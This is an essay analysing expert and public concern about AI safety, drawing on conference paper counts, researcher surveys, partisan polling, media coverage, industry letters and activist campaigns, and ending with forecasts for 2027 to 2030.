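The first AI safety laws owed more to experts than to voters, so it matters how many experts share the concern. AI researchers study safety more than they used to. The share of papers at ten leading conferences that dealt with it rose from about 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Researchers' opinions seem to have changed earlier and by less. In 2016, just under half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and by 2022 about 70% did. But the median researcher's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%.

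### What a citation can show

Researchers cite work that they rely on, dispute or mention only as background, so a citation is good evidence that they noticed the work but poor evidence that they agreed with it.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio leads, but argues that the AI safety movement has its roots in eugenics and leaves anti-Black racism out of its idea of catastrophe. A count of the report's citations would not distinguish critics of the movement, like Silva, from its supporters.

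Background citations are just as hard to interpret. Two of the field's landmarks, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), each have thousands of citations. The second, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, turned a general worry about accidents into five research problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) cites both works in a short history of the field, but those citations don't show whether Roytburg and Miller expect superintelligence to be dangerous.

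Average citation counts can also mislead, because a small number of articles receive most of the citations. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, found that the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article (ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*). In ETO's newer figures (*AI safety*), the most-cited articles are about 14% of those with American authors but receive roughly two-thirds of that group's citations.

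### How many papers are about AI safety?

Publications on AI safety have increased every year or nearly so since 2016, according to the literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). The best yearly figures start in 2019. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS:

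| Year | Safety papers | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Silva's count covers ten conferences and gives nearly the same shares: 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The two counts include many of the same papers and used closely related language models, so they don't confirm each other as strongly as independent counts would. Silva also ran samples through another company's model. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, but only 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to it.

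Few of these papers are mainly about catastrophe. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, 72% deal with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended, and only 28 are mainly about controlling uncooperative AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva concludes that research on catastrophic risk is almost absent. That seems too strong, since many people study interpretability in the hope of catching a deceptive model. But a company that only wants a polite chatbot also needs red-teaming, so the 6.4% probably includes many authors who don't share the concern about AI safety.

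The best sign that AI safety is becoming mainstream is who writes the papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers that the analysts could check had one. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of such links, far too few to explain the change. Most safety papers now come from outside the small group that started the field. We can't tell from the counts whether established researchers changed their minds or newcomers arrived with different interests, which is the question raised by Planck's claim.

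### How the definition changes the answer

ETO counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 20 times as many as Silva found at conferences from 2020 to 2025. ETO searched nearly all English-language research and used a much broader definition of AI safety. Its *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the subjects covered. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that ETO's researchers deliberately went beyond existential risk.

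| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Safety, security, fairness and related concerns in all English-language AI research | Up 312% from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of AI research |
| AI Index | "Responsible AI" at leading conferences, including privacy and fairness | 992 papers in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, up 29% |
| Silva | Alignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems at ten conferences | 160 papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, up 263% |

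From 2023 to 2024, the narrow category grew about nine times as fast as the AI Index's broad one. A forecaster using only the broad count would have missed most of that growth.

Even two studies of the same conferences can disagree about which papers count as safety research. Silva looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. Silva classified only 27% of them as safety, 31% as reliability and explanation, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Much of the gap comes from work on making ordinary image-recognition systems more robust, which only Roytburg and Miller count as safety.

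Keyword searches can also make a field look bigger than it is. Roytburg and Miller began with 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", "existential risk" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". Their safety list also included "testing" and "validation", which appear in papers on almost any topic. The two lists matched 11,831 papers, but only 6,442 remained after a language model checked what each paper was mainly about.

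### Correcting for the growth of all research

The number of safety papers can grow while their share of all papers stays the same. If they rise from 1,000 out of 50,000 to 4,000 out of 200,000, there are four times as many, but they are still 2% of the total. The increase then comes from more researchers, or more papers per researcher, rather than from greater interest in safety.

ETO's figures look like an example of this. Safety articles grew 315% from 2017 to 2022 and 312% from 2018 to 2023, and both times ETO put their share of AI research at about 2%. But each share covers six years, and the two periods overlap by five, so the share in 2023 alone could have been well above 2% without changing the rounded figure.

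The broad share appears to have risen a little in the latest data, but the rise may not be real because ETO also changed how it classifies articles. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 altogether. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles, so safety's share would be about 2.8%.

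At the three machine learning conferences, safety's share of accepted papers rose about 25-fold from 2019 to 2026. The number of safety papers rose 111-fold, while the total number of accepted papers rose 4.4-fold.

The correction matters most for papers that haven't been through peer review. arXiv, the free online server where most AI researchers post their work, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Submissions took about eight years to double and then about two to double again, partly because AI tools make papers faster to write. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

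Growth was even faster in AI. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold over those two years. If safety papers in that category had grown fivefold, their share of it would have fallen. Citation counts for landmark works need the same correction. Suppose *Superintelligence* had received 300 citations from papers in this category in one year and 1,500 two years later. A smaller share of the papers would be citing it, even though the increase would look like a surge of interest.

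Dividing by the total number of papers isn't enough if AI tools speed up some subjects more than others. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, compared with 69% of ethics papers. An AI agent can run an automated test overnight, but it can't easily interview people denied loans by an algorithm. Safety's share could therefore rise partly because safety papers have become easier to produce. This is a reason for caution about the increase from 6.1% to 8.3% in 2026, but less so about the jump in 2024, when AI tools could do much less of the work.

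### Do safety and ethics researchers cite each other?

No study seems to have counted how often the AI safety and AI ethics literatures cite each other. The closest evidence is on co-authorship, which Roytburg and Miller chose to study because citations are so ambiguous. They found that 83% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers stayed within either safety or ethics.

Roytburg and Miller describe the divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers as a "schism", but some of their other results are less dramatic. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. The figure was still 53% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration reflects how research networks usually look.

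They also found that a chain of at most five collaborations connects 24% of pairs of safety researchers, 17% of pairs with one researcher from each field and 15% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. The two groups mostly write separately, but they are not isolated from each other.

Safety and ethics papers also differ in subject. Only 11% of the safety papers in Silva's sample mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Silva fears that safety will set the agenda for all evaluation of AI. So far, ethics research has kept growing, from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and its share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. But its share at the machine learning and language conferences alone fell to 4.2%, so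 Silva's concern has some basis there.

The division could weaken the experts' influence, though the arms control specialists of the 1960s influenced policy despite their own factions.

### What AI researchers say they believe

Surveys are better evidence of belief than papers are. AI Impacts has asked authors at leading conferences nearly identical questions several times:

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want safety research prioritized more |
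|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that in the earliest of these results, only 12% wanted safety research to have less priority.

ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that researchers moved their forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task from 2060 to 2047, but did not become more worried. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the median answers to two more direct questions about extinction stayed at 5% and 10%. Over roughly the same period, general concern among the American public rose by 14 points.

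Respondents could want more safety research without being concerned about AI safety, because the survey's definition included making algorithms easier to understand and studying how to maximize AI's public benefits. A question about specific dangers is a better test of concern. In 2023, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. That danger is part of the AI risk framing. In the same survey, 54% called the problem of making advanced AI do what people want very important or one of the most important in the field, but most did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

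Critics argue that the surveys overstate the danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the surveys to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. Worried researchers might also be more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitations did not mention risk, and that the median estimate was still 5% among respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This convincingly answers the charge that activists produced the result.

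The 5% estimate is not necessarily reliable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. People who first saw the odds of some rare events gave far lower estimates. Changes between surveys are more reliable than the 5% itself because the wording stayed nearly the same.

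Later surveys have not settled the question. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed about 4,250 AI researchers for a 2025 study, but only 4% of those they contacted responded. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. A typical AI researcher may therefore lack the specialist knowledge to judge the subject, much as a good surgeon who had never used a microscope lacked the knowledge to judge germ theory.

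### Did experts or the public come first?

If support for more safety research counts as expert acceptance, AI safety gained it between 2016 and 2022, two to eight years after Bostrom's book. Public concern passed 50% on Monmouth's question about the threat to human existence between 2015 and early 2023.

| Case | Expert acceptance | Majority concern | Who came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germ theory | 1882–85 | 1900–10 | Experts, by 15–28 years |
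| Nuclear fallout | 1956 | 1957 | Experts, by about a year |
| Pollution | 1963 | 1968 | Experts, by 5 years |
| Climate change | 1990–95 | 1989 | The public, by 1–6 years |
| AI | 2016–22 | 2015–23 | Probably experts, by a few years |

The AI row is uncertain because the two ranges overlap almost completely. If opinion changed steadily between surveys, researchers passed 50% in about 2016 and the public in about 2019. But supporting more research is easier than saying you are worried, so the comparison probably favors the experts. AI clearly does not resemble germ theory, where doctors were convinced long before most other people. In 2015, 44% of Americans already said they were worried about AI threatening human existence.

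Published papers suggest a different order, with safety research growing after public concern did. Safety made up only 1.0% of papers at the three conferences in 2022, although 69% of researchers already wanted it to have a higher priority. The share rose sharply in 2024, after the jump in public concern. A conference paper often takes most of a year to write and publish, so researchers probably chose the subjects of many 2024 papers in 2023. ChatGPT had also given them a chatbot to red-team. AI researchers seem to have accepted that safety work was worth doing years before many of them did it, whereas many doctors in Semmelweis's time adopted the practice without accepting the theory.

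The growing share of papers about AI safety fits the prediction for expert acceptance. The prediction that experiments would persuade researchers more than open letters is harder to judge, because the 2023 letters were published within months of the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2015 letter is a better test because no comparable product came out at the same time. Four years after thousands of people began signing it, only nine of the 2,701 papers at the three conferences were about AI safety.

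## Will the concern last, and will it divide political parties?

Attention to AI risk did not collapse after the warnings of 2023, as it would have if it had been a fad. But American voters have begun to divide over AI by party. Democrats used to worry less than Republicans, and now they worry more. The gap is still much smaller than the one over climate change, and the parties hardly differ on keeping AI under human control.

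### Did attention fade after 2023?

At the time, concern about AI seemed to peak in 2023. Techdirt's *2023*, a critic's account of that year's "AI panic", lists two open letters, many opinion pieces and a June TIME cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY". It blames news outlets for trying to outdo one another with outlandish claims.

The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* traces which dangers newspapers have linked to the word "apocalypse". By the 1990s climate and disease had overtaken nuclear war, and by the 2010s the environment was well ahead. COVID-19 then caused a spike. In 2023, for the first time, more articles using the word touched on AI than on nuclear weapons. Newspapers have shifted their focus from one danger to another before, so they could shift it away from AI too.

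*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage of AI grew enormously after November 2022 and became more cautious, even alarmist, but left open whether the change would last. The best answer so far comes from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026). Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles for those containing both an AI term and a risk term. Their share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, especially sharply after 2022.

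Companies have also kept talking about AI risk. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) gives the share of annual reports that mention AI as a risk:

| Year of report | Mention AI as a risk |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% |
| 2022 | 4.8% |
| 2023 | 9.8% |
| 2024 | 30.4% |
| 2025 | 41.2% |

The share of companies mentioning the risk in their reports follows an S-shaped curve more closely than anything else in the AI data. If every company will eventually mention it, the growth from 2022 to 2025 implies a logistic rate of about 0.88 a year, or about five years to go from 10% to 90%. Imitation is a plausible cause, because companies and their lawyers read one another's reports. But lawyers seldom have a reason to remove a warning, so the share might stay high even if executives stopped worrying.

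Both counts mostly measure general unease about AI. Shen sorted risks into seven areas, but only four had enough coverage for a daily measure: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. The area that includes severe failures of AI systems was not one of them. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risk in 6.7% of North American coverage of AI risks and 9.0% of European coverage, while societal risks appeared in 50.9% of the North American coverage. Stories about extinction could therefore have surged and faded without changing the totals much. There seems to be no yearly count of these stories. Shen's data also end in December 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation post.

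Downs thought the public drops a problem once it is no longer exciting to watch. AI has had little chance to become boring, since companies keep releasing stronger models and the models keep causing new kinds of incident. He also thought attention fades when many people benefit from the problem's cause. Concern about AI is more likely to fade for this second reason, because millions of people would have to give up something useful if governments slowed AI down.

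Government action may also keep the subject in the news. Shen traced most of the peaks in the misinformation measure to policy events, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. In Downs's account, the public becomes alarmed and governments respond. With AI, the response has also made news, which could sustain coverage through a year without accidents.

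### The parties have swapped places

The flat national figures since 2023 conceal opposite movements in the two parties. Pew's surveys give these shares of people who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| Survey results | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | about 46% | about −15 points |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
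| 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |

Most of the earlier figures come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The approximate Republican figure for 2021 is based on the gap of about 15 points reported in Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The figures for each party include independents who lean toward it.

Since 2023, Democrats have become 10 points more concerned and Republicans 10 points less concerned. This 20-point swing is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between the parties changed by six points from 2025 to 2026, but sampling error alone could explain most of that change.

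The gap is wider on other questions. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI risks "very serious". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll taken about a week later, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The gaps between the parties are nearly equal, at 24 and 22 points, but a Republican politician who wants to slow AI down has the support of most Republican voters, while one who calls the risks very serious has the support of only a minority.

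Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to give high priority to human control of AI, innovation and protecting workers. They differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries. Pew Research Center (2026) similarly found that 54% of Republicans but 34% of Democrats consider it highly important for the United States to lead in AI.

Of these questions, the one about human control comes closest to AI safety concern, and it divides the parties least. That is encouraging for people who want a bipartisan law, but people can agree that humans should stay in control without giving anything up. A question that made them choose between human control and keeping up with China would probably split the parties.

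### Is AI on climate's path?

Some of the new gap may reflect who is president. In March 2025, two months after President Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The headline of Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, based on a February 2026 survey, describes this as a reversal. Voters' views of regulators' technical skill are unlikely to have changed that much, so their answers probably reflected their opinion of the president.

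The Washington Times (2026) reports that the parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but that Democrats now have almost no favorable view of them. This is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's report that 35% of Democrats, compared with 44% of Republicans, became more positive about AI over the past year.

The party gap on climate took longer to open. On the cause of warming, it was 20 points in 2001, 13 years after James Hansen's testimony, and 62 points in 2026, an average increase of less than two points a year. The gap on AI has moved by 20 points in three years, but for most of that time it was closing as Democrats caught up with Republicans. Only one survey since then shows it opening in the other direction. Counting from Bostrom's book, AI reaches the same 13-year point in 2027, so it is now about as old an issue as climate was when the parties' division over it became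 plain.

A similar gap in one poll would not be enough to show that AI is following climate. The stronger signs would be these:

- Pew's gap passes 20 points and stays there.
- Republican concern keeps falling, so that the parties are moving apart rather than rising at different speeds.
- More educated Republicans become less concerned than other Republicans, as some surveys found for climate.
- The gap survives a Democratic president. Climate's lasted through presidents of both parties.

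So far, AI is well short of the first condition on Pew's question, though not on YouGov's. It partly meets the second, and nobody can test the last before 2029.

In another respect, AI in 2026 looks more like pollution in 1970, when voters didn't associate the issue with either party. In Labow's figures, 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. A candidate from either party could still gain by taking up AI safety, but only until voters associate it with one side.

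### Company leaders as messengers

Much of the pressure for a slowdown in 2026 came from inside the industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Ortutay and Sanders report that company leaders want a slowdown too. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Governments could block risky training, and companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

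The best reason to listen to these people is that they see new systems months before anyone else does. Their request for a law that binds every company also makes sense if they are sincere, because a company that slows down alone may just lose customers to a less careful rival.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is that big companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. It deserves to be taken seriously because audits and resident evaluators are a minor expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. Letting the government block training might also keep today's leading companies ahead. Soviet officials similarly suspected that the Baruch Plan would preserve the American lead in atomic weapons.

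Whether Sacks is right depends mostly on the details of a bill. His charge would fit a rule that every developer needs a licence. It doesn't fit the waiting period well, because that would hurt the leading company most, or existing state laws on catastrophic risk, which apply only to large developers. A company might also profit from a rule that it sincerely and rightly believes the country needs.

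Other critics complain that the industry's talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Experiments have not found that reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms, but a magazine cover about the end of humanity takes the place of one about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. Existential risk makes up a small share of news coverage, at least outside the peak months of 2023, which is evidence against the complaint. However, that share doesn't show which articles had the biggest headlines or which ones ministers read.

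Company leaders may be poor messengers to both parties. Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do, but they have warmed less to the companies that make it. Republicans like the companies better, but the White House is telling them that slowing down would help China and that the company leaders' plans are a power grab. If voters take cues from party leaders as they did on climate, Republicans are more likely to follow the president than Amodei. Republican officials who take up the cause would probably persuade more of these voters than company leaders would.

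### Campaigners, protests and money

Until recently, people worried about AI safety mostly avoided mass campaigning. Instead, they took jobs at AI companies, advised officials and wrote policy papers, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". The successes of this approach include testing requirements in the EU's AI Act and Britain's AI Security Institute, which has examined the leading companies' models. Some successes were fragile, such as President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked after about 15 months.

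The public campaigns are small. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, held its largest protest yet in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. By comparison, about a million people marched for the nuclear freeze in 1982. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore.

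Public meetings can strengthen conviction, but they may mainly attract people who already agree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an event. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

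The AI industry funds both sides of the debate over strict rules, but opponents of those rules have more money. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it supports candidates who share what it calls "the pro-AI agenda". Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. These sums were raised or pledged, and they don't measure how many votes either side has changed.

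Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, credits Insulate Britain, whose activists blocked roads, with making home insulation a much more prominent issue. The public disliked the tactics, but Cathy Rogers, a consultant to the lab, told Transformer that more moderate groups then won real policy changes. Researchers call this a radical flank effect. Radicals can also damage the reputation of the whole movement, especially if there is violence. In November 2025, OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown after someone in the activist group Stop AI allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but Anton Leicht worries that such incidents will discredit moderate organizations as well.

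Insulate Britain is a fairly easy test because hardly anyone opposes warm houses, yet the group said it had failed to achieve its goals. AI campaigners face rich opponents who dispute that the danger exists. The nuclear freeze movement is a closer comparison, but historians still disagree about how much it achieved.

In March 2026 Social Change Lab reported a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then said how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored 14, the lowest of all. This may help explain why more than 800 local groups across 49 American states are fighting data centers, while even the biggest protest about extinction has been small.

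Campaigners could respond by talking about energy and water instead. But environmental harm is among the subjects that most divide American voters by party, so the message that recruits the most people could also make concern about AI a Democratic cause. Felix de Simone of PauseAI's American branch, who wants a broad movement, says of the polarization over climate, "We need to avoid this outcome at all costs." Electricity bills may be a safer subject than emissions, since families in both parties pay them.

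Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, prefers the example of the campaign against the slave trade, which quickly won public support despite powerful economic interests. But after the main abolition committee was founded in 1787, Parliament took 20 years to ban the trade and about three more decades to end slavery itself. That pace offers little reassurance to anyone who expects dangerous AI within ten years.

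### Predictions for 2027–2030

Three predictions would help show whether concern about AI is following the path of concern about pollution, climate change or neither. The odds are rough judgments and do not come from the historical lags.

| By | Prediction | Odds | What a miss would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | Pew's party gap is 5 to 20 points, and at least 40% of Republicans are still more concerned than excited | 65% | A wider gap with fewer worried Republicans points to climate's path. A smaller gap suggests that 2026 was a blip |
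| End of 2029, if a Democrat becomes president that January | Democrats again trust the government on AI more than Republicans do, and the gap in concern is less than half its 2028 size | 55% | If the gap in concern stays as wide, voters have sorted themselves over AI itself, as they did over climate |
| End of 2030 | The *Wall Street Journal*'s yearly share of AI-risk articles never drops below 3.9%, half its 2025 level | 85% | Attention has gone through Downs's decline, especially if about half of Americans are still concerned when asked |

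The last prediction is the safest because AI will be in business news for years whether or not anyone fears extinction. A separate yearly count of stories about extinction or loss of control would be a harder test, and a researcher could start it now. If those stories fell by half while the broader count held steady, the public would be settling into general unease about AI and forgetting the warning from Coxon and others.

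A serious accident could make any of these forecasts wrong. The first thing to check after an accident is whether concern rises in both parties. If it rises only among Democrats, party loyalty has come to influence people's concern more than the news does.

A vote in Congress would be better evidence of party division than the polls. No senator voted against the Senate's version of the 1970 Clean Air Act, while the 2009 climate bill barely passed the House. If the FRONTIER Act or a similar bill comes to a vote before 2029, the number of Republicans who support it will show whether the politics of AI safety are closer to those of clean air in 1970 or climate change in 2009.
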